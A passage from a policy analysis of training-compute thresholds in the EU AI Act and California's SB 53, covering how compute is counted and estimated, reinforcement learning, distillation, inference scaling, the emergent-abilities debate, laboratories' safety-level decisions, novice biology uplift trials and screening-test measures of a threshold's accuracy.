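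Calculations repeated to save memory can matter just as much. Training programs often delete intermediate results to free memory, then recalculate them later. If a program does this for the whole model, it repeats the forward pass, and pretraining takes about 8 × N × D operations instead of 6 × N × D. The Commission says to ignore the repetition, and SB 53 doesn't address it. For the model in the table, counting every operation would raise pretraining to 10^26 FLOP and the Californian total to 1.13 × 10^26.

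The European rule is clearer about what compute to include. The Californian rule is easier to apply, but it leaves a developer near the threshold, and anyone checking its figures, unsure whether the model crosses it. These differences don't show that either rule is better at finding dangerous models.

### When another company modifies the model

Companies often take someone else's model and train it further. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that does this becomes the provider of a new model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, the change counts as significant if the modification takes more than a third of the compute that trained the original. If the original posed systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new model does too.

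A relative limit makes some sense. Training on a given amount of text takes more compute for a large model than for a small one, so the same modification could exceed a fixed limit for the large model but not the small one.

The result can change when the original developer keeps its total secret. Suppose the original model took 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train and a company uses another 5 × 10^24 to modify it. That is 17% of the original, so the company does not become a provider. But if the company cannot know or estimate the original figure, the guidelines instead set the cutoff at a third of the legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and the same modification makes the company a provider.

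California appears to treat companies that build on another firm's model more leniently than Europe does. SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, enough computing power to meet its threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose a company adds 6 × 10^25 FLOP of training to another firm's model, which was trained with 1.5 × 10^26. The finished model's total is 2.1 × 10^26, but the company used less than 10^26 itself, so it probably has no duties under the law. In Europe it would owe the full set of duties, because the compute it added is more than a third of the original model's.

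The Commission expects few modifications to meet its criterion for now. It chose one third because it expected that much extra training to change a model significantly, but the guidelines cite no measurements to support this. Results from reinforcement learning, discussed below, suggest that far less training can produce large changes.

### How accurate the developer's figure is

A developer can calculate its total from the model's design, as in 6 × N × D, or from its hardware. The hardware method multiplies the number of chips, the time they ran, their peak speed and the share of that speed they achieved. The Commission accepts either method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%. A provider that reports 8 × 10^24 FLOP may therefore have used up to 1.04 × 10^25. A model with a reported total between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 could be on either side of the European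 threshold.

That margin is small compared with the tenfold gap between the European and American thresholds. The lack of verification is a greater weakness. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that the EU, US and UK approaches all rely on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical means of verifying them. The European Commission has at least been able to fine providers since 2 August 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

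### How outsiders estimate compute

Researchers who want to test a threshold usually have no access to developers' records. Most rely on Epoch AI's database, and Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how the database's figures are obtained. Epoch AI records the developer's published total if there is one, and otherwise prefers to count operations from the model's design and data. If the design is secret, it uses the hardware method. For instance, OpenAI disclosed that its image model iGPT-L took about 2,500 days of work by one V100 chip. The chip's peak speed is 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second, so if it achieved 30% of that, training took 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

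When a model's design and hardware are both secret, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from its test scores. It fits S-shaped curves to the scores of models with known compute, then uses the curves to find how much compute the model probably took. Epoch AI warns against using these estimates to study how compute relates to test scores, because they already assume a relationship between the two. For the same reason, they can't be used to test whether dangerous capabilities rise with compute.

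Epoch AI gives each record one of three confidence labels, each with a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. "Confident" means within a factor of 3 in either direction, "Likely" within a factor of 10, and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. Epoch AI uses GPT-4 as an example of "Speculative" because the estimate relies on second-hand reports about chips and training time. For an estimate of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the range is about 6 × 10^23 to 6 × 10^26. GPT-4 is the model that best explains where both legal thresholds came from, but on this evidence its training compute could have been anywhere from below both thresholds to above both.

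GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, is an example of how uncertainty builds up in compute estimates. Epoch AI estimates that it was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. An H100 has a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second, and large runs typically achieve 30% to 50% of the peak. Using all the low values gives 9 × 10^25 FLOP, just under the American threshold of 10^26. Using all the high values gives 7 × 10^26. The true values are unlikely to all be at the low end, so the model was probably above the threshold.

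The database is also incomplete. According to Our World in Data, a publisher of research data, about half of the 1,102 models that Epoch AI classes as notable had no compute figure in December 2026, and many of those were among the newest leading models. A count of models above a threshold is therefore likely to be too low. Both laws also include fine-tuning in training compute, but Epoch AI records it separately from its main training total.

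### What a factor-of-three error does near the threshold

Suppose an outsider estimates that a model took 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train, with an error of up to a factor of three. The true value could be from 2 × 10^25 to 1.8 × 10^26, so the model may or may not be above California's threshold. The table gives the chance that a model is above the threshold, for several estimates and for each of Epoch AI's labels, assuming errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

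| Estimated compute | Within 3× | Within 10× | Within 31× |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10^25 | 4% | 19% | 28% |
| 6 × 10^25 | 22% | 36% | 40% |
| 2 × 10^26 | 85% | 69% | 63% |
| 5 × 10^26 | 99% | 87% | 78% |

Even with the best label, an estimate between about 3.3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26 doesn't settle whether a model is above the threshold. Training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year over the long run, and at that rate a series of models would take about 18 months to cross this ninefold range.

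The error also makes comparisons of risk less reliable. On the example curve in the previous section, a model trained with 10^26 FLOP has a 4.7% chance of being dangerous. If its true compute is a third of that, the chance is 1.2%, and if it is three times as much, the chance is 17%. A harmless model at an estimated 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP and a dangerous one at an estimated 8 × 10^25 would therefore provide almost no evidence about the threshold, because the dangerous model may have used more compute. A harmless model at 10^27 and a dangerous one at 10^24 would be far better evidence, provided the estimates were not speculative.

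### Reinforcement learning

Both laws count reinforcement learning, but until recently it added little to the total. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training, the training that follows it. Around September 2024, developers found ways to train models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods cut the pretraining needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. In its illustration, a model with $20 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training performs as well as an earlier one with $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training. The estimate is rough, rests on limited data and varies with the test.

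In its 2025 report on DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese developer DeepSeek described applying reinforcement learning directly to a pretrained base model. The model's average score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong school students, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek later reported that this stage took about 101,000 chip-hours, less than 4% of the roughly 2.8 million used to train the base model. If a second company had done the same work on DeepSeek's model, its compute would have been far below the Commission's one-third mark.

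Training compute totals may come to reflect reinforcement learning more clearly. Epoch AI reported that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every four months, and that this could not continue for much more than a year before reasoning training took up most of the budget. After that, any further increase in reinforcement learning would noticeably raise the total. Epoch AI also predicted that GPT-6 would take more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5. It estimates that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took about 9.4 × 10^26 FLOP, the highest figure in its database.

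### Distillation

Distillation adds even less compute. DeepSeek used R1 to produce about 800,000 training examples and fine-tuned smaller models on them. One of these, a 32-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 72.6% on the same contest after distillation. The same base model reached only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning instead.

Even if each example had 10,000 tokens and the model was trained on all of them three times, the extra training would total 24 billion tokens, or 0.13% of the 18 trillion used in pretraining. The Commission would add the compute R1 used to generate the examples to the model's total if the examples were not public, but it would not add the compute used to train R1.

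Evidence from 2026 shows that distillation happens on a large scale, but not how much it improves a model. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's disclosure that MiniMax had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude. They had expected companies that could learn from the leaders to spend less on experiments and a larger share on final runs. MiniMax's share for final runs, 22.6%, fits that pattern, but it falls to about 12% without the company's video models, and Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few to establish whether the pattern holds.

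Epoch AI asks, without answering, whether a teacher model's training compute should count towards its student's total. Including it would give a better idea of where the student's abilities came from. But one teacher can train hundreds of students, and the teacher's full compute would be added to each student's total, however weak the student was. A small model that had learned only to summarise emails would count as a frontier model if its teacher was trained with 10^26 FLOP. The student's developer may also not know how much compute was used to train the teacher.

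### Longer reasoning at inference

Training compute excludes inference compute, which a trained model uses when it runs, unless the model's output becomes training material. A user can let a model reason for longer, or have it attempt a problem many times and pick the best answer. When DeepSeek took the most common answer from 64 attempts, its reinforcement-learning model's score rose from 71.0% to 86.7% with no further training. At 10,000 tokens per attempt, that would take about 5 × 10^16 FLOP per question. Answering some 70 million questions this way would use as much compute as pretraining the base model.

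Ansari (2026) finds in *Beyond Training* that the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's emerging code of practice attach no duties to inference. The paper suggests that a capability requiring 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in one pass might require only 10^24 in a model that reasons or samples more. This hundredfold saving is only an illustration, but the capacity to use more inference is growing quickly. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity to run AI agents grew much faster than the underlying computing capacity, which grew 2.6-fold.

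In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that what this could mean for regulators depends on where the extra inference takes place. If it happens mainly when people use a model, training thresholds lose much of their value, since the system's abilities depend partly on how much the user pays to run it. Regulators would get some benefits in return, because the first systems to match human experts might be too expensive to run in large numbers, and stolen or freely published weights would be less useful to anyone without many chips.

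If developers instead use the extra inference inside training, the consequences are harder to predict. A model could reason at length, its developer could train a new version to reach the same answers quickly, and the cycle could repeat. Ord thinks this might only restore the old pace of progress, or might allow a model to improve rapidly within a company. The Commission's rule on private synthetic data should count much of this compute, and SB 53 should count any part used for reinforcement learning, but neither law counts inference by users.

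A threshold can still select models for testing under these conditions, but the tests have to allow for heavy use. An evaluator who gives a model one short attempt at each task may clear a system that would succeed if given 64 attempts. A developer could also exploit the limits of any counting rule, so a regulator needs some power to examine models below the threshold.

### Does a strong base model still matter?

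Defenders of thresholds can reply that all three methods depend on a strong model. Reinforcement learning can reward a good answer only if the model sometimes produces one, distillation needs a capable teacher, and longer reasoning helps little if the model keeps making the same mistake. If strong base models take a lot of compute to train, a threshold will still cover the models that matter.

DeepSeek's results support the claim that a strong base model is needed. Reinforcement learning took its own base model to 71.0% but Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter model only to 47.0%, although the two base models had used almost the same training compute. DeepSeek's has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Alibaba's took about 3.5 × 10^24. DeepSeek's model, a mixture of experts, is much larger in total, with 671 billion parameters.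 Whatever made it the better starting point, a compute threshold could not have separated the two. Distillation then closed the gap, using a teacher model that was itself below both legal thresholds.

Mathematics is a favourable case because a program can check the answers to contest problems, and the problems require little specialist knowledge. Help with a biological weapon may depend more on what a model learned in pretraining, and gains there could be smaller.

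Evidence from frontier models is mixed on whether more training compute makes a model more capable. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding, although Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, had more pretraining data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals. But OpenAI went back to using a very large amount of training compute for GPT-6 Astra, which it is unlikely to have paid for if scale no longer helped. Yet most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP, including reinforcement learning, according to a company disclosure discussed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*.

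A model does need a good base, but that does not justify a threshold as high as 10^26 FLOP. DeepSeek's base model, trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, was strong enough for large gains. If the same proves true of dangerous capabilities, that is an argument for an initial filter closer to that level, with light duties because most of the models it selected would be harmless.

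## Does risk jump at some amount of compute?

In *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the computer scientist Sara Hooker asks whether a model's risk profile changes at some "inflection point" in compute. The phrase could mean a sudden jump or only a faster rise. She concludes that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing quickly, so there is little scientific support for an exact threshold.

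To justify a compute threshold, legislators would have to predict which dangerous abilities appear at which scale, and Hooker finds that such predictions have a poor record. Code generation has improved predictably across ten orders of magnitude of compute, but other abilities have improved erratically. Many scaling laws are fitted to fewer than 100 data points, because each point requires training a whole model. Regulators also want forecasts far beyond the existing data, where small errors grow.

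Known harms show no obvious jump at the legal thresholds either. Larger models tend to produce more toxic text and memorise more private data, but Hooker notes that both effects already appear far below 10^25 FLOP. The executive order set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. xTrimoPGLM, a model of protein sequences, took about six times that many, and Hooker does not think such models pose a decidedly different risk from earlier ones. She made this judgement without testing what the model could help someone do.

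These arguments are strong against anyone who claims to know that risk jumps at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. They are weaker against using a compute threshold as an initial filter, which Heim and Koessler defend, because a regulator who cannot predict what a larger model will do has a reason to test it. The two sides mainly disagree about whether a rough filter is worth having, and evidence that risk does jump at some amount of compute would do much to settle that disagreement.

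### How to test for a jump

A direct test would need many models with known training compute. Evaluators would give every model the same dangerous-capability tests, with the same tools, time and number of attempts. They would then plot the results against compute and check whether a smooth curve fits them as well as a curve with a step or a bend.

Let x be the base-10 logarithm of training compute, and let q be a model's success rate. Analysts often convert q to log-odds, y = ln(q/(1 − q)), because a percentage cannot keep rising in a straight line once it nears 100%. The three candidate curves are:

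- smooth: y = a + b·x
- step: y = a + b·x, plus an extra amount s once x exceeds c
- bend: y = a + b·x, plus d·(x − c) once x exceeds c

Here s is the size of the jump, d is the change in slope, and c is where either occurs. The analyst tries many values of c and keeps the one that fits best. Adding a step or bend to a curve always lets it fit the data at least as well, so the analyst needs further evidence for one, such as better predictions for models left out of the fit. Repeating the analysis on random resamples of the data shows how precisely it locates c.

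Researchers in other fields use this method. *Monitoring Limits in DAO Governance* (2026) applies it to online organisations whose members vote on proposals. Up to about nine proposals a quarter, a 1% increase in proposals went with an increase of about 1.1% in active voters. Beyond that point, the increase in voters was only 0.6%. The study used data on the same organisations over many quarters, whereas each AI model has only one training-compute total.

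The first obstacle is that there are too few models. Suppose an analyst has 20 models spread evenly over a range of compute, and that models with equal compute typically differ by a factor of about 2.7 in their odds of success. Even if the analyst knew in advance to look for a step in the middle of the range, the step would have to multiply the odds about sixfold to stand out from chance. With 80 models, a 2.4-fold step would be enough. Having to search for the step weakens the test further, because random variation will often look like a step somewhere. In mid-2025 only a handful of models had passed 10^26 FLOP, so there was almost no data above the American threshold.

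Newer models tend to be trained with more compute, but also with better data and methods. When developers began training models to reason at length in late 2024, scores rose for reasons that had little to do with total compute. On a graph of scores against compute, that rise could look like a jump at a particular amount of compute. An analyst can reduce this problem by comparing models released within a few months of each other, or models of different sizes that one developer trained in the same way, but either choice leaves fewer models to compare.

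A test can also be too hard for small models and too easy for large ones. If every small model scores 0% and every large one 100%, a gradual improvement in ability will look like a step. A good test would include tasks of widely varying difficulty, so that weak models solve some and strong models fail some. Errors in compute estimates can instead make a real step look like a slope. When estimates may be off by a factor of three, some models will appear on the wrong side of the step.

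None of the studies below runs this test on dangerous capabilities between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. Most of them concern ordinary abilities, such as arithmetic, in much smaller models.

### The debate over emergent abilities

The idea that abilities jump with scale owes much to Wei, Tay and colleagues' *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022). They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. They gathered published scores from several families of models and plotted them against training compute. On many tasks, scores stayed near chance over a wide range of compute and then rose well above chance. The table shows some of the abilities they listed and the compute at which each appeared.

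| Ability | Training FLOP | Model family |
|---|---|---|
| Adding eight-digit numbers, with written working | 8.9 × 10^19 | LaMDA |
| Adding and subtracting three-digit numbers | 2.3 × 10^22 | GPT-3 |
| Solving mathematics word problems by reasoning in steps | 1.3 × 10^23 | LaMDA |
| Answering exam questions in 57 subjects (the MMLU test) | 3.1 × 10^23 | GPT-3 |
| Answering questions that invite common misconceptions | 5.0 × 10^23 | Gopher |
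| Telling apart the meanings of a word in context | 2.5 × 10^24 | PaLM |

The highest figure is about 28,000 times the lowest, and all are below the European threshold. If each ability has its own jump, a general-purpose model's risk should rise in many small steps at different amounts of compute. A single large jump would require several dangerous abilities to appear at about the same amount of compute, or one ability to add far more risk than the others.

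The last row shows how hard prediction was. Even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-meaning test. Its developers suggested that the model's design or training objective might be the cause. Google's PaLM later passed the test with a similar design and about eight times the compute.

Wei and colleagues warned that better data or a different design can lower the compute at which an ability appears. For example, training one family of models to follow written instructions made the smaller versions worse and helped only at about 10^23 FLOP. Other researchers soon got the same benefit from smaller models of another type.

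The graphs also had wide gaps between models. GPT-3's two largest versions took 2.3 × 10^22 and 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP to train. These differ by more than a factor of thirteen, a wider gap than the one between the European and American thresholds. A score that was low for the smaller version and high for the larger one might have jumped somewhere between them or climbed steadily.

Even so, the idea influenced policy. Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that claims of emergent abilities made it natural for officials to fear "crossing the line" and to treat the compute needed to cross it as decisive. They see this as one reason compute, which began as a practical bottleneck for research, became a stand-in for the risk that someone would use AI as a weapon.

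### Jumps that come from the scoring

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that scoring can make steady improvement look like a sudden jump, because many tests give credit only if every part of an answer is right.

Suppose a task has ten steps, any error makes the whole attempt fail, and errors on different steps are independent. A model that gets each step right with probability p completes the task with probability p^10. The compute figures in this example are invented.

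| Training FLOP | Accuracy per step | Average steps right | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 50% | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 10^23 | 60% | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 10^24 | 70% | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 10^25 | 80% | 8.0 | 10.7% |
| 10^26 | 90% | 9.0 | 34.9% |
| 10^27 | 98% | 9.8 | 81.7% |

Accuracy per step rises steadily, by 8 to 10 percentage points with every tenfold increase in compute. Success on the whole task stays below 3% up to 10^24 FLOP, then climbs from 11% to 82% between 10^25 and 10^27. The last column alone could therefore give the mistaken impression that ability jumps near 10^26.

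A test with few tasks exaggerates the effect. If the evaluator sets 100 such tasks, the model with 60% accuracy per step is slightly more likely than not to fail all of them and seem to lack the ability completely. With 10,000 tasks, it would succeed on about 60.

Schaeffer and colleagues checked this explanation on four sizes of GPT-3, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. The largest model seemed to gain the ability suddenly when they required the whole answer to be correct, but performance improved smoothly with size when they counted the wrong digits in the same answers. They then generated more test questions and found that even the smallest model got the whole answer right more often than chance.

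Schaeffer and colleagues also reviewed BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests that had supplied many of the claimed jumps. More than 92% of the claimed jumps appeared under two scoring methods. One required an exact match with the right answer, and the other gave full marks if the model rated the correct option most likely and no marks otherwise. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps disappeared when the researchers scored the probabilities the models gave to each option. The researchers also produced new "emergent" abilities in image models by choosing a strict enough measure.

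The second kind of scoring uses a pass mark. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises gradually with scale but the test reports only whether it exceeds a set value. The reported ability jumps from 0 to 1 at that value, so the scale at which the jump appears depends on where the test's designer set the pass mark.

Scoring does not explain every sudden jump in ability. Wei and colleagues had already considered this explanation and objected that abilities also seemed to emerge on multiple-choice tests, where there are no partly correct answers. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) lists tasks that showed sharp jumps even with partial credit, including modular arithmetic and converting text from the phonetic alphabet. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) likewise finds that careful measurement reduces irregular results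 but does not remove them.

### Abilities that appear at a given loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, measured a model's progress by its pretraining loss instead of compute. They trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, then gave the models 12 tests in the two languages.

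Models with the same loss performed about equally well, regardless of their size or the amount of training text. On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, made up of exam questions and mathematics word problems, scores stayed near chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, then began to rise. The pattern on the exam questions persisted when Du and colleagues measured the probability that a model gave to the right answer, so all-or-nothing scoring could not fully explain it. A third measure, which averages squared errors in the probabilities, improved before that point, but Du and colleagues argue that such an improvement need not mean a model has become better at the task.

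This result is closer to a bend than a step, in the statistical test's terms, because scores were flat above a loss of 2.2 and rose gradually below it.

It also gives little support to a fixed compute threshold. A small model trained on a lot of text can reach the same loss as a large model trained on less, but with a different compute total, and better methods change that total again. A regulator could not just use a loss of 2.2 as the threshold, because loss depends on the text a developer uses. *Small-Scale Experiments* cites evidence that loss corresponds closely to capability as long as the pretraining data stay the same, but companies train on different data. The experiment was also small by current standards. By the 6 × N × D formula, Du and colleagues' largest run took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, about a twentieth of the European threshold.

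### Why identical training plans can give different results

Most studies of scaling train one model of each size. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained many copies of each and changed only the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters. In one experiment, they trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the copies split into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not.

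As the models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, but the share of copies that succeeded rose much more gradually. A researcher who trained one model of each size could therefore see a sudden jump or a smooth rise, depending on luck. The copies still split into successes and failures when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error, so strict scoring did not cause the split.

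They found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters. They reset its final layers in 80 different ways and trained each version further on news text mixed with exam questions. When exam questions made up 5% of the mixture, nearly all the versions scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required multiple-choice form. At 10% the versions split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored around or above chance. When the model was three times as large, every version scored around or above chance at 10%.

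This suggests how a jump and a smooth curve can both be real. Each model either has an ability or lacks it, while the chance that a model has it rises gradually with scale. That chance corresponds to p(C) in the formula for when scrutiny is worth its cost, so a regulator could face a gradual risk curve even if every dangerous ability appeared suddenly. However, one part of the curve was abrupt: no copy below a minimum size learned the general addition method, and a group of copies succeeded as soon as the models reached that size. The minimum was well below the size at which most copies succeeded.

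Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined the inner workings of ten copies each of five small Pythia models during training, using simple tasks such as continuing a repeated sequence. The probability a model assigned to the right answer stayed close to zero, then rose sharply between two saved versions. The timing varied from copy to copy, and some of the smallest models never learned the task. Larger models learned it earlier on average, and all ten copies of each of the two largest models learned it.

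The sudden gain came when a model learned an attention pattern, which determines which earlier words it draws on. When Baherwani and colleagues copied the later version's attention patterns into the earlier one, most of the ability appeared at once. This jump is more convincing than one seen only in test scores because it has an identifiable cause. But the largest of these models took less than 10^21 FLOP to train, and repeating a sequence is far simpler than finding a flaw in software.

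A broader review also gives little reason to trust predictions from a curve fitted to smaller models. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance on specific tasks closely followed a simple scaling law in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to an experiment could completely change the trend. In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still described it as contested whether emergent abilities appear suddenly.

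There is good evidence that individual abilities can appear suddenly in individual models, but none that these jumps cluster at 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP. The same findings are a reason for regulators not to rely on smooth extrapolation, since the next model may have an ability that the last one lacked.

### When laboratories judged models dangerous

If risk jumped at some amount of compute, leading companies' decisions to apply stronger safeguards to their models might cluster there.

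Anthropic made its first such decision in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). ASL-3 is a set of protections against theft of the model and against its use in making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 Protections* explains that the company had not determined whether the model needed them. Its policy required the stricter level unless it could show that the model was far enough below the capability threshold. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* adds that the company could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training develop such weapons.

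Part of the evidence was an "uplift" trial, which measures how much a model improves what people can do. Time's *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic* reports that the company compared novices who tried to create a bioweapon using the model to others who used Google or older models, and biosecurity experts graded the results. Techzim's *Claude Opus 4 Pushes Boundaries* (2025), citing Anthropic's own report, says that plans made with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as those made with the internet alone. Claude Sonnet 4, released at the same time, stayed at the lower safety level.

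OpenAI followed in July 2025, when it treated ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and run programs, as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry. The company defines this as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* states that OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the system could do this and made the decision as a precaution. OpenAI used almost the same words about GPT-5's reasoning model in August.

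Compute does not explain when OpenAI classified its systems as High. ChatGPT agent belonged to the same family as o3, an earlier reasoning model, with web browsing and other tools added. *ChatGPT Agent evals and safeguards*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the two performed similarly on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests, although OpenAI classified only ChatGPT agent as High. The analysis adds that ChatGPT agent was the first system for which OpenAI's safety case depended on safeguards. GPT-4.5, released several months earlier, had therefore not been classified as High, although it probably took more compute than GPT-5, whose reasoning model received that classification.

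Anthropic's decision is harder to interpret. Opus 4 was larger and more expensive than Sonnet 4 and may have taken more compute to train, which would fit a link between compute and danger. But Anthropic did not publish the training compute for either model, and two models are too few to tell whether risk jumped or rose steadily between them.

Models also reached the companies' thresholds for different dangers at different times. OpenAI took precautions over biological risks with ChatGPT agent, but did not classify it as High in cybersecurity or AI research. Naming a single amount of compute at which models become dangerous would mean ignoring these differences.

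These decisions also don't necessarily reflect jumps in risk, because a company that asks whether it can still rule out danger is applying a pass mark to its test results, and a small improvement can move a model from one safety level to the next. The date of the decision shows when the company could no longer rule out danger, which may be well before or after the model could help someone cause great harm.

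### What trials with novices found

Two larger trials published in February 2026 tested how much mid-2025 models helped novices with biology. One was done on computers and the other in a laboratory, and their results were very different.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices difficult questions and computer-based tasks, allowing up to 13 hours for the longest. Participants with access to models, including o3 and Claude Opus 4, were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. On three of the four tests that experts had also taken without AI, the participants with models outperformed the experts. Yet the models often did better alone than with a novice, which suggests that the novices did not make full use of them.

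*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of 153 people with little laboratory experience, who spent 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. The researchers randomly gave some participants access to leading models, with safety filters switched off, and the rest only the internet. Participants worked through tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. Of those with models, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without.

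So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Participants with models got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Of the three core tasks, participants succeeded most often at cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without. A later analysis that combined the tasks estimated that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6 times. The results suggest modest help and make a very large effect unlikely for those models and users. Considerably stronger models have come out since.

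Neither trial can show whether risk jumps at some amount of compute, because participants could switch freely between models and the researchers did not compare models by training compute. To look for a jump, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with models just above and just below the suspected amount of compute. If 6% of participants succeeded with the weaker model and 12% with the stronger one, each group would need about 350 people for a good chance of detecting the difference, compared with about 77 in the trial by Hong and colleagues.

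### How capability turns into harm

The ten-step example also shows how a jump in harm could be real. If an attack fails unless every step succeeds, completing 80% of the steps kills no one, so scoring only the final result is the correct way to measure danger.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) calculates how small gains in per-step accuracy affect the length of task a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability p and cannot correct its errors, the longest task it can finish half the time has about ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps. That is 69 steps at 99% accuracy and 693 at 99.9%. A gain of less than one percentage point, which a short test might not detect, lets the model finish tasks ten times as long at the same success rate.

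They tested this by giving models a list of words with a number for each and asking them to keep a running total. Most models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best open model tested made a mistake within 15 turns more than half the time. Larger models went much longer without a mistake. Real models didn't fit the formula, though, because their accuracy fell as the task went on, especially after they saw their own earlier mistakes. Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided this problem.

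That training made a sharp difference with very little extra compute. In a single turn, DeepSeek-V3 could not complete four steps without writing out its reasoning, while DeepSeek-R1, built from the same base model, completed more than 100. If such reliability can turn a harmless model into a dangerous one, harm could jump with little change in training compute.

The amount of compute at which harm jumps also depends on the task. With 80% accuracy per step, a ten-step attack succeeds 11% of the time if any error ruins it. If the attacker can see each failure and try every step up to three times, accuracy per step rises to 99.2% and the attack succeeds 92% of the time. Someone attacking a computer can often retry within seconds, while replacing a failed cell culture may take days. Cyberattacks could therefore become practical at a lower level of ability than biological attacks, in which case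 no single compute threshold would match both.

Risk across a whole society may rise more gradually than the risk from any one attacker. Attackers differ in skill, money and patience, and their plans have different numbers of steps. An expert may need help with only two steps, while a novice needs help with twenty. Each attacker's chance of success could therefore jump at a different level of model ability, and total harm would then rise steadily. A jump in total harm is more likely if many attackers are stuck at the same step and one new ability gets them all past it.

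For similar reasons, a jump on a benchmark may have no effect on harm. When Zhao and colleagues' models rose from near zero to 25% on exam questions, they had learned to answer in the required form, and random guessing would score 25%. Even a real gain in knowledge matters little if something else was holding an attacker back. In Hong and colleagues' trial, models gave clear instructions for growing cells but often suggested the wrong genetic sequences and materials for molecular cloning. Participants with models ordered supplies sooner than those without, but were about as likely to order the correct ones.

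## Counting the dangerous models a threshold catches and misses

If risk does not clearly jump at any level of training compute, every threshold will cover some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones. One way to judge a threshold is to count both errors, as researchers do with screening tests. A mammogram picks out women who should have further tests to establish whether they have cancer, and researchers can later count how many cancers it found and how many healthy women had further tests they did not need. A compute threshold used as an initial filter similarly picks out AI models that should be examined further.

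Three ratios describe how well a screening test works:

- Sensitivity is the share of all dangerous models that are above the threshold.
- Specificity is the share of all harmless models that are below it.
- Precision is the share of models above the threshold that are dangerous.

The following example is invented. There are 60 models, and someone has tested all of them thoroughly.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
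|---|---|---|---|
| Above the threshold | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Below the threshold | 4 | 44 | 48 |
| Total | 10 | 50 | 60 |

Sensitivity is 6/10, or 60%. Precision is 6/12, or 50%, and specificity is 44/50, or 88%. Compute is informative here, since a model above the threshold is six times as likely to be dangerous as one below it, but the threshold still misses four of the ten dangerous models.

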